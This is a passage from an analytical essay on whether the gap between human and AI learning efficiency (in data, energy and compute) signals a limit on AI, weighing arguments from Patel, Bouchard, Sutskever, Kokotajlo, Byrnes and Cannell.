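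Increasing a model from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion would shrink a 50,000-fold gap in data to about 12,000-fold, and an infinitely large model would still leave a gap of about 7,000-fold. Patel therefore concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". To describe human learning, the formula would need a much smaller B or a larger β, and adding parameters changes neither.

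Patel says that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and he is right. If the two exponents are equal, the factor is 2^(1/β). It would reach 10,000 only if β were about 0.075, a fifth of the corrected value.

### Objections to the calculation

The formula describes one way of training a model. Hoffmann and colleagues trained transformers, the standard design for language models, on fewer tokens than their text collection contained, so the models didn't need to reread anything. They attribute the data penalty to taking a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text. A person can reread a difficult page or think about it for a week. We can't tell from the formula how much a model could learn from a small library by studying it repeatedly, or by a quite different procedure.

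Some newer training methods help networks learn more from the same text. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, speculates that very large networks could generalize as people do if developers trained them with unusually large adjustments at each step and strong penalties against memorizing. If that worked, size would matter much more than Patel's calculation implies. But the networks would then be on a different scaling curve, so Patel could count the training method as the discovery he says is needed.

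The formula is also least reliable for models that are very large relative to their data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared it with hundreds of training runs and found the largest errors where model size and data were most out of balance. They proposed a law in which the two interact:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The extra exponent k doesn't change the condition for the best split, and two models with equal loss still have equal sums inside the brackets. Patel's calculation therefore still works, with new values of α and β. Videau and colleagues' exponents from their two main sets of runs give factors between 2.6 and 8.6, so their more accurate law supports Patel's conclusion.

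Some evidence suggests that oversized models do worse than the formula predicts. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five models with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter from their main fit. For unknown reasons, these models had losses up to 70 percent higher than those of models trained with similar amounts of computation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the original formula also becomes less accurate when extrapolated to more computation, which is another reason not to trust its exact value at infinity.

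A more serious problem is that the calculation compares models at equal loss, and loss is a poor measure of what people learn. People don't grow up practicing next-token prediction, and language models are better at it than people are. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model trained on 200 million tokens would have a loss of about 3.73, against 1.97 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion. These losses are roughly equivalent to guessing among 42 and 7 equally likely tokens, respectively. A person might predict text no better than the infinitely large model and still reason far better.

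The calculation counters the suggestion that brains learn quickly just because they are big, but it doesn't measure the gap between people and models or show that the gap comes from a single ingredient. Several modest improvements could multiply together to produce it, and a small drop in loss might help a model learn new tasks much more quickly.

### Bouchard's argument that general intelligence is far off

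In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the gap to argue that the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the end of 2032 is well under 1 in 1,000. AGI means an AI system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems as competently as a person. Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly, and that no collection of slowly learned skills can replace that ability.

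Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the strategy game StarCraft II at the level of top players. After learning from records of human games, it practiced against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. To keep the estimate of the gap low, Bouchard exaggerates how much a human could practice. A person who played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much.

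DeepMind was able to supply the extra practice, but Bouchard gives five reasons why this won't work in general. The first is electricity. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that expanding reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as companies already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Bouchard also argues that AI learns much less well from video than from text, and that many skills leave too little data. Therapy sessions are private, for example, and so are many negotiations. Better methods or new records could relax these limits.

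The fourth reason, that the world keeps changing, is the most closely related to sample efficiency. According to Bouchard, some top players suspect that AlphaStar's win rate leveled off because the few people at that level played it repeatedly and learned to beat it. AlphaStar did not learn from those games. Bouchard thinks it had the advantage in a best-of-five match but would lose a best-of-100 match played over a month.

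Poor sample efficiency could plausibly limit what AI can do when data is scarce. Suppose a person adapts to a new tactic in 10 games, and an AI system needs 2,500 times as many, or 25,000. Its opponents would change tactics again long before it had played that many. More money wouldn't help, because the data wouldn't exist.

However, the figure of 2,500 comes from initially learning the game, and a trained system may need far fewer examples to adapt. Language models can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example in the prompt. Bouchard's argument depends on how quickly trained systems adapt, which AlphaStar's total practice time doesn't measure.

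Bouchard's fifth reason is that language models generalize weakly even when they have plenty of data. As evidence, Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. Bouchard also doubted that a million times more data and computation would change this. AI models have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. These results show that a system with poor sample efficiency can do original work, though they don't show that the models learn from few examples.

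The forecast is also more confident than the argument allows. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a shorter post by Bouchard, lists six problems that researchers must solve: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Bouchard thinks AGI will take as long as these problems take to solve, and that this is hard to predict. That leaves little basis for the forecast's odds of less than 1 in 1,000 over seven years.

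### Sutskever's remarks on generalization

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks the main problem is generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to something new. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first.

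He used this to explain why models did well on tests but made strange mistakes in ordinary work, such as bringing back one bug while fixing another. Companies choose which tasks to use for reinforcement learning, and he suspects they often choose tasks that resemble the tests. A model that generalized well would still learn broader skills from those tasks, but one that generalizes badly improves mainly on the tests.

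Sutskever bases his case for a missing ingredient on the skills people learn easily. Evolution may have given people a strong prior for seeing and moving, because their ancestors needed those abilities for hundreds of millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have done the same. People still learn these skills reliably and from little data, so he infers that they have a better learning method than AI, as well as a head start. The inference isn't conclusive, since people may learn mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes.

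Sutskever described one improvement, the value function, in detail. In simple reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way how well the model is doing, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. He expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks a model could learn the same things without one, only more slowly. He has a different, better learning principle in mind, but he wouldn't describe it because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely, so outsiders can't judge it. He has a stake in being right, because his company has raised $3 billion and is relying more on new research than on scale.

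Sutskever told Patel that systems a hundred times larger would be different, but that he didn't believe the increase would transform everything. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified on X that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing.

### How much each author claims

The weakness of present methods could mean that no AI can learn as people do, that present methods can't, or that they can match what people do only by using a lot of resources. None of the three writers thinks such learning is impossible for every kind of AI. Sutskever regards people as proof that it can be done, but says it may be harder if neurons do more computing than researchers think. Bouchard expects researchers to solve all the problems eventually, barring catastrophe. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called himself "moderately bearish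 in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term".

| Author | Can some AI learn as people do? | Will scaling present methods get there? | What can present methods do anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Yes | No | Many common office tasks, after very wasteful training |
| Sutskever | Yes | No | Keep improving, with something important missing |
| Bouchard | Yes, eventually | No | Impressive work where data are plentiful and little changes |

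Patel and Bouchard disagree most about the last column. Patel accepts that wasteful training can be worth the money. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, because the reading would take longer than a lifetime and the person could then work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model that way once and use it everywhere. If teaching a skill costs $100 million and customers use it a billion times, the training adds 10 cents to each use.

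The same arithmetic suggests that poor sample efficiency would still matter for skills that are rarely needed. If customers need the skill only 10,000 times before it goes out of date, each use has to cover $10,000 of training cost. Patel therefore expects AI companies to do well with common tasks but is less sure about jobs that often involve unfamiliar problems. He counts software engineering among those jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

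AI companies hope to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers work out how AI can learn from less data. In December 2025, Patel called it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI. By June 2026, he treated the question as open and had promised a separate essay on it.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that such systems could succeed. It grants that AI researchers may at first learn and generalize less well than human ones, and that they will rely heavily on what people have already written about transformers. When they discover a new technique, there will be no textbooks or blog posts about it. But if this handicap makes every step take, say, 50 percent longer, progress can still accelerate, because each step can be shorter than the one before. This reasoning assumes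 that the handicap only slows the work. If finding a better way to learn requires the ability these systems lack, people will have to find it for them.

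## The view that the gap is almost no evidence of a limit

The arguments from energy and from data both use the brain's efficiency as evidence of how hard intelligence is to build. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) argues that it is very little evidence. Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario, was responding to people who thought transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, must be far off because brains are complex, mysterious and efficient. He replied that evolution would have made brains that way even if a larger and cruder machine could do the same job. His reply also applies to the claim that a limit will keep AI from ever becoming transformative, because that claim is stronger than the claim that transformative AI is far off.

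### Why brains would be efficient in either case

Suppose a simple neural network could match a person if it were ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long. Kokotajlo concludes that human brains would look no different in that world.

The cruder design would be impractical for animals. A brain ten times the size would use about ten times the energy, or 200 watts, which is twice what a person's whole body uses now. It would also make the animal less mobile, and a human baby's head would not fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times as long would leave far more time for a predator or an accident to kill the child before it could reproduce. Evolution therefore favors instincts, specialized brain regions and fast learning, which provide the same ability with a smaller brain or less experience. These refinements also take almost no extra resources to find,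 because natural selection already acts on millions of animals over millions of generations.

Kokotajlo adds that some of the brain's complexity may have little to do with ability. An animal with a powerful but blank brain might have no interest in mating or raising young. Much of what evolution built into the brain may be there to make animals want such things, and an engineer who only wanted to match the brain's abilities could leave it out.

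This explains why brains are efficient, but the gap also depends on AI being inefficient, which economics can explain. Electricity and web text are cheap compared with the engineering work needed to use less of them, so a company will often choose a wasteful method that works now.

Sutskever observes that people learn mathematics and programming quickly, although evolution had no time to prepare them for either. This doesn't undermine the argument, because if long childhoods are dangerous, evolution should favor a better general method of learning as well as better instincts. His observation may show that people have such a method, but it doesn't show that a machine needs one.

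### The gap as evidence

Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by that ratio:

odds of a ceiling after seeing the gap = odds before × P(gap if there is a ceiling) / P(gap if there is none)

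Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but his argument implies that a gap is about as likely whether or not AI has a ceiling. Suppose a gap is 95 percent likely if AI has a ceiling and 90 percent likely if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who thought a ceiling was 50 percent likely should raise that to about 51 percent, and someone who started at 10 percent should raise it to about 10.5 percent.

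Adding more facts of the same kind doesn't strengthen the case much. Raising a 50 percent belief to 75 percent would take about twenty independent facts, each with a ratio of 1.06. The brain's efficiency, complexity and mysteriousness are not independent, because evolution tends to produce them together.

The answer depends mostly on how likely the gap would be without a ceiling:

| Chance of the gap if there is a ceiling | Chance if there is none | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
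|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 99% |

A large enough gap would belong in the bottom rows. A machine that matched one 20-watt brain would have to use 60 billion times as much power as the brain to take up all the generating capacity the United States had in 2022. If the best designs anyone could build had a gap that large, no obtainable power supply could offset it, and the gap itself would establish a conditional ceiling. Stiefel and Coggan's factor f, even after correction, is over a hundred times larger than 60 billion, so their argument would be strong if f measured what an intelligent machine needs. But on contest mathematics, where people and models do the same work, even the least efficient of the strong open models used only about twenty times as much energy as a very good student.

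A gap that widened as performance improved would also be better evidence of a limit than a gap at one level of performance. Suppose the slow learner in the earlier invented example leveled off at an error rate of 0.15 instead of 0.05. It would need 400 times as many examples as the fast learner to reach an error rate of 0.20 and 3,600 times as many to reach 0.16, and it would never reach 0.15. We would expect the ratio to climb like this just below a ceiling, though it can also climb for other reasons.

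The likelihood ratio is different for the claim that AI lacks an ingredient. Patel calculates that even an infinitely large model would need thousands of times as much text as a person, which would be surprising if brains and language models learned in the same way. The calculation is therefore fairly good evidence that people learn by a different method. But a missing ingredient limits what AI can do only if nothing else can do its job, and the size of the gap is little evidence of whether something else can.

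### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo uses the invention of the airplane to show that a crude design can be enough. He imagines an optimist and a skeptic arguing in the late 1800s. The optimist expects flying machines within a few years of engines matching bird muscle in power per unit of weight. The skeptic replies that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or how they stay stable, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them.

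He then compared engines over time with the help of a research assistant. Their power-to-weight ratio rose through the nineteenth century and reached that of bird muscle around the time the Wright brothers first flew, in December 1903.

Figures from the period also show engines getting much lighter for their power. The engineer Octave Chanute introduced Wilbur Wright's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901) by recalling that engineers had long considered the lack of a light motor the great obstacle to flight. He gave weights per horsepower for engines of the day and of fifteen years earlier. The table adds the Wrights' own engine, which *1903 Engine* lists at 12 horsepower and 180 pounds, and the engine that Charles Manly rebuilt for the aviation pioneer Samuel Langley, which Google Arts & Culture describes.

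| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotive, about 1886 | 200 | 8 |
| Lightest steam engine, about 1886 | 60 | 27 |
| Light gasoline or gas engines, 1901 | 12.5–15 | 110–130 |
| Light steam engines, 1901 | 10 | 160 |
| Wright brothers' engine, 1903 | 15 | 110 |
| Langley's engine, 1903 | 2.4 | 680 |

The last two rows, however, show that a light engine was not enough, and that by 1903 engine weight was not the main obstacle. Langley's engine had about six times the power-to-weight ratio of the Wrights', and no engine beat it until 1906. His aircraft still failed on its last attempt, nine days before the Wrights succeeded.

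Wright had made the same point to the engineers two years earlier, saying that people already knew how to build suitable wings and engines, and that once someone could balance and steer a machine, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". The Wrights thought this problem remained unsolved mainly for lack of practice. They estimated that the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, despite making some two thousand flights. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), reports that the brothers saw control as the basic problem and the engine as secondary. They worked on control with gliders, and began building the engine only shortly before Christmas 1902.

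Kokotajlo accepts that insight and experiment decided who flew first, but thinks the decade depended on engines. This is plausible, since the lightest steam engine of 1886 weighed four times as much per horsepower as the engine that flew in 1903. Chanute's remarks also suggest that better engines made flight respectable enough for engineers to work on, which would have sped up progress on the other problems.

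The history gives less support to his broader claim that more of a key resource makes the remaining problems easier. He means that a working design becomes easier to find because more of the possible designs are good enough, not that a failed design will work if someone makes it bigger. But the Wrights learned to control a glider with no engine. His example of a simple craft with powerful rotors and a low center of gravity also doesn't work as he described, as he later acknowledged, because hanging the weight low doesn't stabilize it. Extra power would keep a clumsy craft in the air, but someone would still have to work out how to steer it.

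The case for more computation doesn't depend on the comparison with aircraft, however. Larger networks have generally performed better, and developers can also use computers to search for better designs, whereas an engine can't be used to find a better wing design.

### How efficient aircraft became

Kokotajlo points out that a bird as wasteful as an airplane would probably die quickly, while airplanes work fine. For the comparison he cites AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), which covers two animals and ten machines. It measures efficiency in two ways. One is distance per unit of energy, and the other multiplies that distance by the mass of the flyer. These are its middle estimates, except for the Zephyr, which has only one:

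| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

Adjusted for mass, the Wright Flyer was about fifty times less efficient than an albatross, but it could still fly. The 747 is only about four times less efficient (estimates range from 1.7 to 7.7), and it carries hundreds of people across oceans, which no bird can do. So a machine can surpass animals at an important task while being less efficient, and engineers can improve its efficiency later.

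Birds are no longer more efficient than every aircraft. In 2022, AI Impacts added the Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft that scores about fifty times higher than the albatross by mass. But the scores leave out the energy that the albatross gets from wind and the Zephyr gets from sunlight, and counting it could change the comparison considerably.

The choice of measure matters even more. By distance alone, which ignores how much each one moves, the albatross is over 100,000 times more efficient than a 747. Comparing the power of a data center that serves millions of people with the power of one brain is the same mistake. AI Impacts calls its figures weak evidence about what evolution or engineers could achieve, since the sample is small and neither the animals nor the machines were optimized only for these measures.

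### How much one analogy can prove

Kokotajlo himself points out most of the weaknesses in the engine data. His assistant couldn't find the power or weight of many early engines. Most of the steam figures are for whole locomotives, and he guesses that the engine makes up about half of a locomotive. The line for bird muscle comes from one species. He doubts that better data would change the overall picture, and engines improved so much that errors of a factor of two probably wouldn't change it either.

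It matters more that he chose the example. He says he settled on power-to-weight before he saw the data, which helps, but he already knew when airplanes were invented. A writer who looks for a technology that fits a theory can usually find one. If ten technologies had biological counterparts and each had a 20 percent chance of fitting by luck, the chance that at least one would fit is 89 percent. Finding a good example would then be nearly as likely if the theory were false as if it were true. That puts the likelihood ratio close to 1, which weakens the argument from flight just as it weakens the argument from the gap.

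Other comparisons might support the opposite view. Stars produce energy by nuclear fusion, and engineers have spent decades trying to do so economically on Earth. Flight may also have been unusually easy to engineer, since insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved it separately, while intelligence like ours seems to have evolved only once. Kokotajlo calls his case weak evidence and asks for a broader study of machines with biological counterparts.

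Engineers working on flight also had a theory they could use to work out what they needed. According to Hobbs, the Wrights had calculated that about 8 horsepower would be enough before they built an engine that gave 12. There is no comparable theory of how much computation intelligence takes. Kokotajlo proposes a milestone: enough computation to train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. He deliberately leaves open how to measure it. By Olin-Ammentorp's count, between 4×10^22 and 4×10^23 signals cross a brain's synapses over twenty years. A recent training run uses around 10^26 operations, at least 200 times as many. AI passed the milestone some time ago if a signal counts as about one operation, but hasn't reached it if a signal counts as ten thousand.

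### Two conditions for a sound argument

Kokotajlo doesn't claim that every argument from the brain must fail. He objects to those that name a property of brains, note that AI lacks it, and conclude that powerful AI is far away. To work, such an argument has to show two things:

1. Powerful AI probably needs the property.
2. Researchers probably won't achieve it soon after AI systems have enough size and training.

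The invention of flight shows how an argument could fail either test. In 1895 a skeptic could have pointed out that no flying machine was as energy-efficient as a bird, and that nobody could control one in the air. The argument about efficiency failed the first test, because airplanes didn't need to be as efficient as birds. The argument about control passed the first test but failed the second, because the Wrights solved the problem within a few years.

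The second condition has to be stricter for a permanent ceiling, because a property that takes fifty years to achieve would only delay AI by fifty years. Stiefel and Coggan's argument fails the first condition, since they don't show that a machine must reproduce the detail inside neurons. Patel, Sutskever and Bouchard make some case for the first condition, but they all expect researchers to find better ways of learning eventually, so none of them is arguing for an absolute ceiling on AI.

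### A better argument from data

Kokotajlo thinks data efficiency can support a good argument against powerful AI coming soon, and he sketches one, drawing on work by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. It has these premises:

1. Transformative AI must learn about as efficiently as people. Call centers and truck driving supply plenty of data, but automating them wouldn't transform the world. Running a company, leading an army, designing chips or writing papers on AI theory might. A slow learner in one of those jobs would make many expensive mistakes, or the world would change before it had learned enough.
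2. Researchers have tried for decades to make AI learn that efficiently, and have failed.
3. Making networks a few orders of magnitude larger won't be enough. Larger networks do learn from less data, but the trend leaves them short of people.
4. Using computers to search for a better design probably won't work either, because evolution needed an enormous search.
5. Efficient learning shouldn't require a network as large as a brain. If researchers can't achieve it with small networks after decades, one more decade with large ones is unlikely to be enough.

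These premises imply that transformative AI is probably decades away. Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had made up the premises as claims that would persuade him if true, had not checked them, and suspected that some were false.

Several of them can now be tested. The first includes a prediction about particular jobs. AI systems that still train on trillions of words have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is evidence against the premise for theoretical work. It is weaker evidence about leading an army, where nobody can retry a failed decision a thousand times or have a program check the answer.

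The third premise has held up best. Patel's calculation supports it, though only for the usual way of training.

The fourth premise treats the search for a better learner as something like evolution, which involves no understanding of why one design works better than another. AI agents can now write code, run experiments and use the results to decide what to try next. The premise is false if they find methods that need much less data, but it becomes more credible if they run a great many experiments and keep finding only small savings.

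In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, is a problem for the fifth premise. Small language models do it poorly and large ones do it much better, so failure with small networks doesn't reliably predict failure with large ones. A defender of the premise could reply that large models can do this only after training on trillions of words. The dispute is then about what counts as a learner's data, and whether that includes a person's evolutionary past.

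The argument also has a version that doesn't need the first premise. A model of fixed size that needs 50,000 times as much data also needs 50,000 times as much computation. Even if such a model could do transformative work, it can't until someone can afford to train it. This version gives a reason to expect a delay, which shortens as computation gets cheaper.

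## The view that the gap shows room for improvement

Developers could also get more from the same computation with better methods, and some researchers take the brain as proof that much better ones exist. A person learns a language, a trade and perhaps some physics with a 20-watt brain and a few hundred million words. They argue that learning this efficiently must be physically possible, since people do it, and that AI systems that need far more energy and data must be wasting most of what they use. On this view, a large gap shows that AI developers still have much to gain.

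Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) hold a moderate form of the view. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, they look for biological principles that could guide AI development. The founders of the AI lab Flapping Airplanes are more ambitious. They want to make models 1,000 times more data-efficient, and they call the brain "the floor, not the ceiling" for AI, according to TechCrunch's *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is the floor, not the ceiling*. The lab got a large investment without having a product, so the thousandfold gain is still only a target. Patel estimates that a frontier model trains on at least 50,000 times as many words as a person hears and sees by adulthood, so a thousandfold improvement would still leave at least a 50-fold gap.

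The slogan also overstates the evidence. A working brain shows that something can learn with a brain's resources, but not that anything could learn with less or become more capable than a person.

### Byrnes's case for a better method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, makes one of the boldest estimates of how much AI could improve. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that an AI system as capable and as fast as a person would need about one gaming graphics card, both to train from scratch and to run. His standard for "capable" is high, and includes being able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

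He bases the estimate largely on his views about what the brain computes and how, rather than on how little data people need, so evidence that children take in more data than their word counts suggest would do little to change it.

Byrnes also argues that the brain's method must be fairly simple. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He attributes most of this ability to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a mostly uniform learning system made of about 100 million similar units. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what those units do, but nobody has turned one into a program that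 can do what a cortex does.

He thinks language models lack this method and make up for it with enormous amounts of computation and engineering, and he doesn't expect them ever to reach superintelligence. Like Patel and Sutskever, he thinks something is missing, but he focuses less than they do on what AI can't yet do and more on how little computation it would need once someone found the missing piece.

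Byrnes argued that such a method could exist even though companies have spent billions of dollars on AI without finding it, because important ideas can stay hidden for a long time even when the reward is large. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had not proved despite a $1 million prize. He also expected people to discover the better method, with language models remaining research aids, much like search engines. That prediction looks weaker now that AI models have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, because models that can do original mathematics might also find a better way for machines to learn.

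### How much computing a lifetime takes

The standard estimate of the brain's computing power comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform tasks as well as a brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he trusted most multiplies the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses each second, between 10^13 and 10^15, by 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

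Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second would be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. His figures are not minimums, because the method that needs the least computation for a task may be very different from the brain's.

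A brain learns while it runs, so multiplying its speed by its age gives a rough total for the computation behind everything it has done and learned. At 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs 10^24 operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Ostrovsky's figure for a recent training run is around 10^26, a hundred times as many. The table shows how much the comparison depends on Carlsmith's estimate. Its last column gives the time that one Nvidia RTX 4090, a top gaming card of 2023, would take at its full speed of 8.3×10^13 operations per second.

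| Brain's operations per second | Operations in a billion seconds | Size of a 10^26 training run in comparison | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10,000 times as large | 4 years |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 1,000 times as large | 38 years |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 100 times as large | 380 years |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | The same | 38,000 years |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | One ten-thousandth as large | 380 million years |

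For most of the range of brain computation that Carlsmith found plausible, developers already train AI with more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime. If AI still can't do everything a person can, it must lack something else, such as the right method or data. At the top of the range, though, a frontier training run uses only as much computation as a brain does in one lifetime, so the brain's method may be no more compute-efficient than today's methods.

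The ratio of 100 is not quite an efficiency gap, because a person and a model end up with different abilities. A frontier model can recall far more facts than any person and has helped solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, but it still can't do some things that most adults find easy.

### From a lifetime to one graphics card

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an earlier essay by Byrnes, explains his figure. He started from Carlsmith's method and chose values near the low end. He thought 10^14 was a better estimate of the number of synapses in the brain than 10^15, and that one operation per signal was enough, partly because some of what neurons do with their inputs looks like simple logic. This gave him an upper bound of about 10^14 operations per second, close to what the RTX 4090 can do.

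Byrnes thinks the true requirement is much lower, because a chip could carry out the brain's method directly without imitating neurons. He compares this with programs that let a computer play games written for the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to copy the console's behavior perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster. Less faithful programs had played the same games in the 1990s on 25-megahertz machines, about eight times faster than the console. Byrnes would lower the requirement by a factor of perhaps 100 for this reason, but he acknowledges that he gives no justification for the number. The comparison also doesn't establish how much of a neuron's behavior a machine could safely leave out.

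That factor matters a great deal for training. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that the new kind of AI will train with a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. The 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained that year took about 6×10^23 operations. A thousandth of that is 6×10^20, which one RTX 4090 could do in 82 days. But spread over a twenty-year upbringing, that is only about 10^12 operations per second, a hundredth of his upper bound. So the claim that one card is enough for training seems to depend on the factor he didn't justify.

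Without it, a single card would take about 24 years to get through a twenty-year upbringing. Byrnes expects training to take perhaps two weeks, which would require more than 600 cards, or over 6,000 at Carlsmith's central estimate. A startup could afford 600 gaming cards, so Byrnes's broader conclusion that a small group could train such a system would hold even if he is wrong by a factor of 100. It would not hold at 10^17 operations per second, because training would then take over 600,000 cards.

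The system also has to fit in the card's memory. Storing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes, or thousands of cards. Byrnes argued that a brain holds far less knowledge than that, perhaps 10 gigabytes. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex stores roughly the knowledge in a language model of the time, that this would compress to about 10 billion bits, and that the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density. He explained the surplus of synapses by noting that they also do calculations, so the brain may need many copies of one fact. In 2024 he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. He kept his main conclusion, but 100 gigabytes would not fit on the card, which he had assumed to have 16 gigabytes of memory.

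A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* raised another problem, which is that graphics cards run neural circuits very differently from brains. Most of the brain's synapses are idle at any moment. If a card had to update all 100 trillion synapses a hundred times a second, including the idle ones, it would need to do 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Byrnes's upper bound. A good program might skip the idle synapses, but it would lose some of the speed that graphics cards gain from doing large, regular calculations.

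In 2023 Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer could run a system as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. This estimate was for a few years after people had learned how to build such a system, and it excluded training. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he had called it plausible, meaning a chance of more than about 25 percent, that training would cost under $10 million. Other forecasters expected AI to need far more computing power. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in early 2023 was 3×10^17 operations per second, about 3,000 times his upper bound, even though its test for human-level AI was easier than his.

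### Where the improvement would come from

By Byrnes's own numbers, the brain, once it has learned, uses operations no more efficiently than a language model. He assigned a tenth of the cortex, or 10^13 operations per second, to the kind of work that GPT-3 does, and allowed 0.3 seconds for a thought. That is 3×10^12 operations per thought, compared with about 3×10^11 for GPT-3 to process one token and learn from it. GPT-3 is then about ten times more efficient if one token is worth one thought, which is a very loose comparison.

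The big difference is in learning. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. Extrapolating from language models gives an estimate of several hundred million for the same ratio in AI. If Byrnes is right, most of the room for improvement is in how AI systems train. This fits the earlier comparisons of energy per task, in which trained models were often about as efficient as people.

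Byrnes sees many ways for a machine to surpass the brain. Developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and combine what the copies learn. These changes would mostly add ability by using more resources, and none of them requires a more efficient method than the brain's. He doubts that AI will use computation much more efficiently than brains do, though it might save perhaps a factor of two by leaving out things a scientist's work doesn't need, such as the sense of smell. He agrees with Flapping Airplanes that the brain doesn't set a limit on ability, but he gives little support to the idea that machines could learn from much less data than people do.

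Byrnes also expects the improvement to arrive suddenly. He thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years. This is much more speculative than the claim that a better method exists. We can see from the brain what a finished method can do, but we can't learn much from it about how quickly engineers could get a half-working version to perform as well.

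### Cannell's objection from physics

If the brain were already close to the best that physics allows, there would be little room above it. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, argued this in 2022 for energy efficiency. His argument has to explain away a very large number. Landauer's limit for erasing one bit is

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to 3×10^−21 joules. If a 20-watt brain does 10^15 operations per second, it uses 2×10^−14 joules for each, about seven million times the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has similarly claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limits of thermodynamic efficiency.

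Cannell replied that the bare limit is the wrong standard, for three reasons:

1. A switch that uses only the minimum energy gives the wrong answer half the time. Reliable switching takes considerably more.
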